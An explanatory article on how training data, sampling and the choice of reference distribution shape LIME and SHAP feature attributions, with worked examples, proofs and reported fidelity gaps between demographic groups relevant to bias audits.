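# How sampling and training data change post hoc explanations of black-box models, and what this means for bias audits

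## What post hoc explanations are and where data enters them

Post hoc explanation methods are procedures for finding out why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used, can work on nearly any model. Each returns a list of scores, one for each piece of information the model received. Lenders, hospitals and public services use such lists to justify decisions to the people concerned and to show that they comply with the rules. The scores depend on the model and also on data, which enters the process at more points than is apparent from the list.

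Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, whose loan application a credit-risk model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the three main reasons as the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, on the same model, application and prediction, lists her savings, her checking account and her credit history instead. Based on the first list, Alice should ask for a smaller loan, but based on the second, she should save more. The lists differ because of random sampling inside the explanation method. Alice is a made-up name, but the example uses German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants.

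A black-box model is one whose outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complex to read. A post hoc explanation is an account of such a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A feature is one input, such as income or age, and a feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) criticises the field for having no clear and unique definition of "explanation". Feature attributions are better defined than most explanations, since a formula specifies each score. But Ghidini also points out that explanation methods usually give a single result without showing how much it would vary on another dataset, and this problem applies to feature attributions too.

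### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. So LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood, and the user reads the simple model instead. The stand-in is called a surrogate model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Perturb the case. LIME makes many altered copies of the record, changing some features and leaving others alone.
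2. Query the black-box model on every copy and store its outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a handful of features. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

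Here $f$ is the black-box model and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered copy of the original input $x$, and $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$, a string of ones and zeros that marks which features still match the original. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error weighted by $\pi_x(z)$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and in the original paper it caps the number of features.

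LIME can make altered copies of a photograph by greying out patches, or of a text by deleting words. A table of applicants has no such obvious parts to remove, so LIME uses training data to generate the copies. According to its documentation, it draws numerical values from a normal distribution scaled to the training data's means and standard deviations, and draws categories according to the training distribution. By default it makes 5,000 copies and divides numerical features into quartiles. An income of 30,000 may fall in the bottom quarter of one training set and the second quarter of another, so a score for "income in this band" may refer to a different group of people in each case.

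The copies are drawn at random, so chance also affects the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant copies less weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The second view seems safer, because the nearby copies used to fit the surrogate are still drawn at random.

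A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the black-box model's predictions. LIME is designed for fidelity near one case, which does not guarantee fidelity elsewhere. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to that case, there may be no linear surrogate that fits well. The software returns a measure of fit, $R^2$, along with the scores, so a user can see when the fit is poor.

### SHAP

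*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts instead from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In its method, SHAP, the members are the features and the earnings are the model's output. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature joins a group of others, averaged over all the groups it could join.

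There is a snag. A model built for ten inputs will usually not run on six, so "absent" needs a meaning. The documentation of SHAP gives the usual solution, which is to replace the missing feature with values from a background dataset. That dataset is the reference sample, a finite set of records that stands in for the reference distribution, the population against which the method compares the case. Take an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To find out what payment history does alone, SHAP keeps "good", borrows the other two values from each reference record in turn, runs the model each time and averages the outputs:

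$$v_x(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

$S$ is the set of features treated as present, and $x_S$ holds the applicant's own values for them. $K$ is the number of reference records, and $z^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds the $k$-th record's values for everything else. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\bigr],$$

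where $N$ is the set of all features, $d$ is their number and $|S|$ is the size of the group that feature $i$ joins. The bracket is the change that $i$ makes on joining. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The scores add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output on the reference sample. In other words, SHAP accounts for the distance between this applicant and those other people.

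Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 0.8 for applicants with both late payments and low savings, and at 0.2 for everyone else. The applicant being explained has both. The reference sample consists of two people with good savings, one of whom has late payments. With neither feature taken from the applicant, the average output is 0.2. Adding the applicant's late payments leaves it at 0.2, since both reference people have good savings. Adding low savings instead raises it to 0.5, since one reference person has late payments. Adding both gives 0.8. With two features every weight is ½, so late payments score ½(0 + 0.3) = 0.15 and low savings score ½(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.45. If the reference sample is instead two people without late payments, one of whom has low savings, late payments score 0.45 and low savings 0.15. The main reason given for the refusal changes from low savings to late payments,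 although the model and the applicant are the same.

The exact sum runs over $2^{d-1}$ groups for every feature, so in practice the software often samples groups instead of trying them all. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights. The reference sample is usually a compromise too. According to SHAP's documentation, users can take the whole training set for small problems but should consider a single reference value or a clustered summary for larger ones.

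Lundberg and Lee first defined the output for an absent feature as the model's expected output given the features still present. To make the calculation manageable, they then assumed that features are independent, which leads to the filling-in described above. Features in real data are seldom independent, so the model may have to score impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment.

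### The process behind the records

The reference sample and the training data both come from a data-generating process, the social and statistical mechanism that produces the records, including who gets sampled and how variables affect one another. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one. A protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts decisions, affects a second variable. A third variable also affects the second, and the second and third together set the probability of the outcome. The second variable can act as a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected attribute that can carry its influence. Leaving the third variable out of the model creates an omitted-variable problem.

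This process can change in two ways that matter later. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. A lender that moves online and attracts younger customers experiences covariate shift if people with the same finances repay as before. Concept shift is a difference in $P(Y\mid X)$. For example, people with the same income and savings may have a different chance of repaying after a recession, or the chance may differ between groups. Mhasawade and colleagues study differences between groups.

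Data can change an explanation's scores, as it did for Alice, or its fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate imitates the model. A difference in fidelity between demographic groups is called a fidelity gap. Scores and fidelity can change independently. Two surrogates can fit a model equally well but rank its features differently, and a surrogate can fit one group poorly while its feature ranking stays the same.

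### Six points of entry

In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) distinguish the training dataset from the explanation dataset, which contains the records that an explanation method uses. They say it is crucial that both datasets come from the same distribution, because otherwise the explanation may not suit the model's behaviour on the data it was built for. Data enters at these two points and at least four others.

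1. The population process. History and institutions shape who has savings long before anyone collects a record. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) speaks of historical bias when the world as it is conflicts with the values a model ought to carry. Simulations vary this point, since their designers write the process and can change one link at a time. Tests against data with a known generating process use it as an answer key.
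2. The choice of whom to sample. An unrepresentative sample may create spurious correlations between a protected attribute and other features, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Simulations vary this too, by thinning out one group or cutting off part of its range, and so do experiments that retrain a model on other samples.
3. Encoding and cleaning. Someone decides that "arrested" will stand for "committed a crime", or splits occupation into a row of yes-or-no columns. An explanation method that fills in those columns one by one can produce an applicant with two occupations at once. Experiments with the preparation of data vary this point.
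4. Training. Other records, or merely another random seed (the number that starts the random steps), can yield a model of similar accuracy with different inner workings. Retraining experiments vary it.
5. The reference sample, or in LIME's case the training statistics from which it draws its copies. Proofs vary this on paper, and experiments that keep the model fixed vary it in practice. Alice's two lists belong here.
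6. The cases chosen for explanation. An auditor who explains only refused applications will get different averages from one who explains them all. Comparisons of fidelity between demographic groups vary this point, with the model and the method held constant.

The first four can change the model, in which case a new explanation may be correct because it describes a different model. The last two do not change the model. Someone who sees only two conflicting lists of scores cannot tell whether the model changed.

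### What an auditor hopes to learn

A bias audit examines whether a system treats groups differently and how any difference arises. It often begins with the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in average decision or score. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, writes it as $\max_a E[h(X)\mid A=a]-\min_a E[h(X)\mid A=a]$, where $h(X)$ is the decision and $A$ is the group. If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

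That figure does not show whether the model uses sex, a proxy for sex or something else that happens to differ between men and women. The remedy depends on which it is, so an auditor would want attributions. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) took a model that predicts high incomes from census data and retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. The score for sex fell to zero, but the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases and the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the new model relied on marital status and family relationship instead. An auditor who checked only the score for sex would have passed the new model. The scores for all the features, which in this method add up to the gap, revealed the proxies. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply the same general idea to census data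 and trace gender unfairness to age, working hours and marital status.

An explanation can identify the feature behind a disparity without showing why that feature differs between groups. SHAP's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates a credit market in which men and women are equally good risks but the records understate women's income. The model rates women as riskier, and SHAP correctly attributes the difference to reported income. It would do the same if women really did earn less. The cause is known here only because the data are simulated, and the right remedy depends on it. Understated income calls for correcting the records, while a real income gap calls for deciding how to treat a real difference in risk.

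## Proofs that an attribution depends on the reference distribution

For a linear model, the SHAP calculation reduces to one short formula, and the reference distribution appears in it explicitly. Take a model $f(x)=b+\sum_j a_jx_j$, with a constant $b$ and a coefficient $a_j$ for each feature, and suppose the features are independent. When SHAP keeps the features in a group $S$ and averages over the population for the rest, the expected output is

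$$v_x(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}a_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}a_j\mu_j ,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the population mean of feature $j$. Adding feature $i$ to the group replaces $a_i\mu_i$ with $a_ix_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The output therefore changes by $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, whichever features joined earlier. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes, and the weights add up to 1, so

$$\phi_i=a_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

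Suppose a risk score is $f=2x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is the number of late payments, and an applicant has three. The attribution to $x_1$ is $2(3-2)=+2$ if the reference population averages two late payments and $2(3-5)=-4$ if it averages five. The same three late payments count against the applicant in the first case and in their favour in the second, although the model has not changed.

If an auditor pools the two populations in equal parts, the mean is 3.5 and the score is −1, halfway between +2 and −4. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that for any model, linear or not, the score against a reference distribution is the average of the scores against its individual members, provided the method fills in absent features independently of the ones it keeps. Oversampling one group in the reference sample therefore moves every score towards the one that group alone would give.

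### Two ways to leave a feature out

The linear formula relied on independent features. When features are correlated, there are two ways to treat one as absent, and they give different scores. Interventional values draw the absent features from the population independently of the features that are kept. Conditional values draw them only from people who share the kept values, so that correlations survive:

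$$v^{\text{int}}_x(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v^{\text{cond}}_x(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose the kept feature is age, and its value is 19. Interventional values combine that age with the work histories of people of all ages, while conditional values combine it only with the work histories of other 19-year-olds. The two definitions are equivalent when the features are independent.

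The difference is clearest for a feature that the model does not use. Let $f=x_1$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal with correlation 0.8, and consider a case with $x_2=1$ and any value of $x_1$. With no features kept, the expected output is 0 under either definition, since $x_1$ has mean 0. With $x_1$ kept, the output is $x_1$, whether or not $x_2$ is also kept. The definitions can therefore differ only when $x_2$ alone is kept.

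Under the interventional definition, fixing $x_2$ does not affect how $x_1$ is drawn, so the expected output stays at 0. Adding $x_2$ leaves the expected output unchanged whether it is added first or last, so its score is ½(0 − 0) + ½($x_1$ − $x_1$) = 0.

The conditional definition uses the information that $x_2$ carries about $x_1$. For standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the mean of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $\rho x_2$, which here is 0.8. So $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8 when it is added first and changes nothing when it is added last. Its score is ½(0.8 − 0) + ½($x_1$ − $x_1$) = 0.4, and $x_1$ receives $x_1-0.4$ instead of $x_1$.

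The general conditional score for $x_2$ is $\rho x_2/2$. The score falls to 0.1 in a population where the correlation is 0.2, and to −0.4 in one where the correlation is −0.8. The model and both averages are the same in all three populations. Conditional scores depend on how features vary together as well as on their averages, so sampling can change the scores by altering either one.

### The dispute over which is right

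Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right quantity all along. They regard a model as a device whose inputs cause its output. Someone who types a different income into the device changes that one field, even if richer people also tend to have more savings. The authors express this with the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by hand as opposed to observing it:

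$$E\bigl[f\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional average. Computing it doesn't require knowing how income and savings affect each other in the world, because the equation concerns only the model's inputs. On this view, researchers who tried to improve SHAP by better estimating conditional values were estimating the wrong quantity.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of value on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone motion data. They took $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as the true attribution, and interventional values came closer to it. Because that formula is the interventional value for a linear model, the test shows how far the two kinds of value can diverge, but not which is correct.

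*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the same model and case can have several Shapley values. Calculating one requires deciding what the output is when features are missing, and researchers have made that decision in several ways. Supporters of SHAP often cite a proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies certain reasonable axioms, but the proof applies only after that decision has been made and does not favour any of the resulting values.

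The authors are especially critical of conditional values. Even if a model doesn't use a feature that the law forbids, that feature's conditional score may be large, which could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses it. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero conditional scores.

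Conditional averages are also difficult to estimate. The most direct method is to average over the training records that share the case's values. If each of the case's values is unique in the data, as often happens with continuous measurements, the only matching record is the case itself, and all features get the same score whatever the model does. Averaging over similar records avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar a record must be. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also counts the need to model these averages as a disadvantage, and says the debate over when to use each kind of value is ongoing.

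The main objection to interventional values is that they require the model's output for people who could not exist. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because outputs for impossible inputs can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Training does not constrain the model's output for such inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also identifies queries outside the data distribution as an important difference between the two approaches.

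Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the explanation's purpose. A refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, so the explanation should be true to the model, which calls for interventional values. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data. Conditional values suit this purpose because they spread credit over correlated genes that are all informative.

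They tried both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because moving a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly the interventional score.

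The gene experiment is a more independent test. The researchers took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. With a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. But interventional values did about as well when the researchers switched to a type of linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

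Chen and colleagues also see a use for conditional values in detecting bias. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Similarly, a conditional score could reveal that a model depends on an excluded sensitive attribute through its correlates. They concede that analyzing correlations alone can also find such proxies.

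Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this same behaviour, and both sides describe it correctly. A conditional score for sex measures how much knowing a person's sex helps to predict the model's output, so it is not evidence that the model takes sex as an input. An interventional score measures the effect of the input itself, and Merrick and Taly prove that it is zero for any feature the model doesn't use, whatever the reference distribution. But a feature the model does use can also score zero. In the linear example, late payments score zero for anyone with exactly the average number, even though the model gives late payments a coefficient of 2.

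### Each reference goes with a different question

Merrick and Taly illustrate the problem with a moving company's hiring model. The model has two inputs, whether an applicant is male and whether they are good at lifting, but it uses only the first, accepting men and rejecting women. In the applicant pool, 10% are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 50% are men who are. For a man who lifts well, the model outputs 1, a recommendation to hire. The table gives his attribution scores under different ways of filling in absent features. The first three rows are Merrick and Taly's, and the last two follow from the same calculation.

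| Source of the absent values | Average output | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants who share the kept values (conditional) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The whole applicant pool (interventional) | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Women only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Men only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the conditional row, lifting and sex get equal credit, because every good lifter in the pool is a man and lifting therefore predicts the decision perfectly. To an auditor, the model would seem to weigh lifting as heavily as sex. The interventional row correctly gives lifting no credit, but its 0.10 for sex looks small for a rule that depends on sex alone. The value is small because the applicant's sex accounts for the entire decision only when he is compared with women, who make up 10% of the pool.

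All the interventional scores in the table are correct, but they correspond to different questions, such as "Why did he get a higher score than the average applicant?" and "Why did he get a higher score than a woman?" Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. They give the example of a student who receives a B+ from grading software. The student would learn more from a comparison with work that earned an A− than from a comparison with all submissions.

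They applied the idea to a LendingClub model that refused a high-income borrower, whose default risk it predicted to be 0.28. When the comparison group was all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the group was accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, these features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the main reason in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. Someone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would have thought the other three features irrelevant to the refusal.

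Sundararajan and Najmi also think that a single comparison record, which they call a baseline, can express the context of an explanation. If the baseline has the same age as the refused applicant, age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They are less comfortable with averages over a distribution. In one of their examples, the model is $x_1+x_2$, each feature is 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If $x_1$ equals 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ equals 2 with probability $q$, the scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$. They object that the scores differ when $p \neq q$, even though the model treats the two features identically.

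Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores ought to differ, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output, and a value exactly at its average contributes nothing. Their reply seems right, since SHAP scores divide up the difference between one output and the average output for a population. The scores +2 and −4 for late payments don't contradict each other, because changing the population changed the average they were measured against.

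The reference is therefore a choice, and whoever publishes the scores should state it. Hwang and colleagues treat the reference distribution as part of the estimand, the quantity that a calculation aims to estimate. Summarising the training data by a few cluster centres, as SHAP's documentation suggests for large problems, changes the estimand. Drawing 100 records at random from the training data keeps the estimand the same but adds sampling error.

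Sampling the reference distribution introduces error, which can be large. Because a score is an average over individual comparisons, Merrick and Taly can compute an ordinary confidence interval for it. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, 100 reference records gave the hour of the day a score of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. A larger sample can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot determine whether all applicants or accepted applicants make the better comparison.

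A company can disclose its reference distribution and still choose a bad one. The moving company could publish scores, disclose that it computed them against its male applicants, and report that sex contributed nothing. An auditor therefore needs to choose the reference, or at least see the scores against several references.

### The same dependence in LIME

LIME's formula has no reference distribution, but its sampling scheme plays a similar role. LIME draws altered copies of the case from all four quartile bands of each feature, and the surrogate's only inputs are yes-or-no values for whether a copy falls in the same band as the case on each feature.

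Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what this procedure yields when the black-box model is itself linear, with coefficients $a_j$. They assumed that the copies follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ for each feature and a common variance $\sigma^2$, and that the weight of a copy shrinks with its distance from the case $x$ at a rate set by the bandwidth $\nu$. As the number of copies grows, the surrogate's coefficient for feature $j$ approaches

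$$\beta_j=\frac{-a_j\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)} .$$

The values $\alpha_j$ and $\theta_j$ are computed from a normal curve that describes the copies after weighting. Its mean is $\tilde\mu_j=(\nu^2\mu_j+\sigma^2x_j)/(\nu^2+\sigma^2)$, a point between the population mean and the case, and its variance is $\tilde\sigma^2=\nu^2\sigma^2/(\nu^2+\sigma^2)$. The value $\alpha_j$ is the share of the area under this curve that lies inside the case's band. Subtracting the curve's height at the lower edge of the band from its height at the upper edge and multiplying by $\tilde\sigma^2$ gives $\theta_j$.

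The formula simplifies to $a_j$ times the difference between the average of feature $j$ inside the case's band and its average outside the band, both taken over the weighted copies. So LIME also makes a comparison, between people in the applicant's band and people in the other bands.

In the late-payments model, suppose $x_1$ is a continuous measurement with a standard deviation of 2, the applicant has $x_1=3$, and the bandwidth is so wide that all copies count equally. If the training data have a mean of 2, the applicant falls in the third quarter of the distribution, and the coefficient is about +1.7. If the mean is 5, the applicant falls in the bottom quarter, and the coefficient is about −6.8. SHAP gave +2 and −4 for the same two means, so both methods give a positive attribution in the first population and a negative one in the second.

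The coefficient also depends on the bandwidth. A narrower bandwidth pulls the centre of the weighted copies towards the applicant. With a mean of 2 and a bandwidth of about 1.4, the centre lies exactly in the middle of the applicant's band. The averages inside and outside the band are then equal, so LIME gives late payments a coefficient of zero, although their coefficient in the model is 2. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that changing a parameter of LIME can make important features vanish in this way. They also show, in a result about fidelity rather than scores, that the surrogate's local error does not generally shrink to zero, even for a linear model.

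*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME's default implementation, for any choice of bands and for models that need not be linear. A feature that the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and small changes to the model change the explanation only slightly. But a case affects its explanation only through the bands its values fall in. Applicants at opposite ends of the same band therefore receive identical explanations, and a small difference that crosses a quartile can change the explanation completely. The analysis also shows artefacts that could mislead a user when the model divides the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do.

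Drawing more copies reduces the noise in LIME's coefficients, but the limit they approach still depends on the bands and the weights. *GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients converge to a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, for a version of LIME with $d$ yes-or-no features. In this proof, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with $d^5\,2^{4d}$. For ten features, the second factor alone is about a trillion, while LIME's default is 5,000 copies. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many models will need far fewer copies.

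### What exact scores reveal about other cases

Suppose an auditor knows the reference distribution exactly, the scores have no sampling error, and everyone agrees to use interventional values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that unless the auditor also knows the model is simple, they still cannot use one applicant's scores to infer with certainty anything about how the model treats anyone else.

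Their definition starts from what the auditor knows beforehand, which they represent as a class $\mathcal F$ of possible models, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one case leaves a smaller class, $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, of models that make the same prediction. Learning the explanation leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the models that also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases. Formally, for a random sample $C$ of $n$ cases from the population $P$,

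$$\Pr_{C\sim P^n}\Bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}\big|_C\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}\big|_C\Bigr)>0 ,$$

where $\mathcal F|_C$ is the set of all prediction lists that models in $\mathcal F$ can produce on $C$. This is a low bar, since the explanation has to exclude only one list, for some samples.

SHAP does not meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth when the data have a continuous distribution that covers the whole input space. Apart from the overall average output, interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's behaviour at points that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. With continuous data, other real cases almost never share one. A deep enough tree can put each of these cases in a tiny region that contains no point sharing a value with the applicant. One can then change the predictions for any finite list of other people without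 changing the applicant's scores.

The same holds for models that add up one curve per feature, if each curve is a tree of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP seems to work perfectly on additive models. A feature's score is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, as in the linear formula. But we can't infer an arbitrary curve's height at one point from its height at a neighboring point.

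Gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each input, are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Changing a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant's position can give it any slope there without affecting the sampled cases. Limiting the function's steepness does not help. The gradient is uninformative even if the auditor knows that the model stays very close to a straight line, because small wiggles can give it any slope at a given point.

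The positive results assume that the function's complexity is limited. SHAP values are informative for trees whose depth is at most some fixed $K$. Such a tree divides the inputs into at most $2^K$ regions, which limits the number of places where it can behave inconsistently. Gradients are informative for functions whose slope is bounded and cannot change too abruptly, and for polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients. An informative explanation may still provide very little information, since a tree of depth 20 can have about a million regions. Günther and colleagues call their criterion necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation.

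The data distribution also affects informativeness. For functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, SHAP values are informative if the data cover the whole space. If two features are always equal, so all the data lie on a diagonal line, the values become fully uninformative, at least for functions with an average output of zero. As in the objection about impossible applicants, interventional values depend on outputs where no real case lies, here away from the line, and one can adjust those outputs to produce any required scores.

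The negative results hold for any finite number of explained cases. A thousand SHAP explanations, whether averaged or listed in full, are therefore not enough to conclude anything with certainty about the next applicant if the model may be arbitrarily complex. Estimated scores are no better, because an estimate cannot contain information that the exact value lacks.

These theorems are about what can be concluded with certainty from the scores. A model that agrees with the scores and behaves erratically elsewhere may be possible, but training may rarely produce one. Günther and colleagues leave arguments about what is highly probable to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. For high-stakes uses, they recommend publishing more information with the scores, such as a bound on the model's complexity or evidence that its behaviour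 is stable near the case. An auditor who can run the model can check more directly by entering the other applicants' records and looking at the predictions.

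## Measured differences in explanation accuracy between demographic groups

A surrogate model can imitate a black-box model closely on average but poorly for one demographic group. People in that group then receive explanations that look like everyone else's but describe the model less accurately. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this difference on four public datasets:

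- Income: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (48,842 records, compared by sex).
- Bar passage: whether a law student passes the bar exam (20,427 records, five racial groups).
- Intensive care: whether a patient dies there (21,139 records, compared by sex).
- Reoffending: whether a defendant commits another offence (6,150 records, two racial groups).

For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black-box models and explained both with four methods. LIME and SHAP explain one case at a time. The other two methods each fit a single surrogate to the whole dataset, either a small decision tree or a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. No model received the protected attribute as an input. They measured fidelity on the 10% of records not used for training or tuning.

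For LIME and SHAP, the surrogate was compared with the model only at the case being explained, not at the altered copies around it. This choice affects the results because the same surrogate can get different fidelity scores on different sets of cases (*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, 2026).

### Two measures of the fidelity gap

Let $B(x_i)$ be the black-box model's output for person $i$, $E(x_i)$ the surrogate's output, and $L$ a measure of agreement, such as 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they do not. Fidelity over all $N$ people, and over the $N_j$ people in group $j$, is

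$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\bigl(B(x_i),E(x_i)\bigr),\qquad F_j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i\in j}L\bigl(B(x_i),E(x_i)\bigr).$$

Balagopalan and colleagues define two gaps for $G$ groups:

$$\Delta_L=\max_j\,(F-F_j),\qquad \Delta_L^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}\bigl|F_j-F_k\bigr| .$$

The maximum gap from the average, $\Delta_L$, is how far the worst-off group falls below the overall figure. The mean gap between groups, $\Delta_L^{\text{group}}$, averages the differences over all pairs of groups. Suppose a surrogate matches the model's decision for 95% of women and 85% of men, and two-thirds of the records are men's. The mean gap is 10 points, but the maximum gap from the average is only 3.3, because the larger number of men brings the average closer to 85%.

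The researchers calculated the gaps for accuracy (the share of matching decisions) and AUROC, as well as the difference between groups in mean error. AUROC here is the chance that the surrogate scores a random case the model classed as positive higher than a random case the model classed as negative. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on a cut-off.

### How large the gaps were

LIME's maximum accuracy gap from the average ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points. The table gives its results for each dataset and model.

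| Data and black-box model | Overall fidelity (AUROC, %) | Maximum accuracy gap from average (points) | Mean accuracy gap between groups (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, logistic regression | 99.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Income, neural network | 95.7 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar passage, logistic regression | 100.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Bar passage, neural network | 93.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 84.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
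| Intensive care, neural network | 92.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 99.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

High average fidelity can conceal a large gap between groups. On the income data, LIME's overall AUROC for the neural network was 95.7%, but its accuracy differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Accuracy for the group with the less accurate explanations was 6.9 points below the overall figure. The ratio of these two gaps implies that this group makes up about two-thirds of the records, which identifies it as men, the majority.

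The surrogates fitted to whole datasets had maximum accuracy gaps of 0 to 13.5 points. Here too, the group with the lowest fidelity was often not the minority. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate, the majority had the lowest fidelity seven times, the minority six times, and a group of intermediate size three times.

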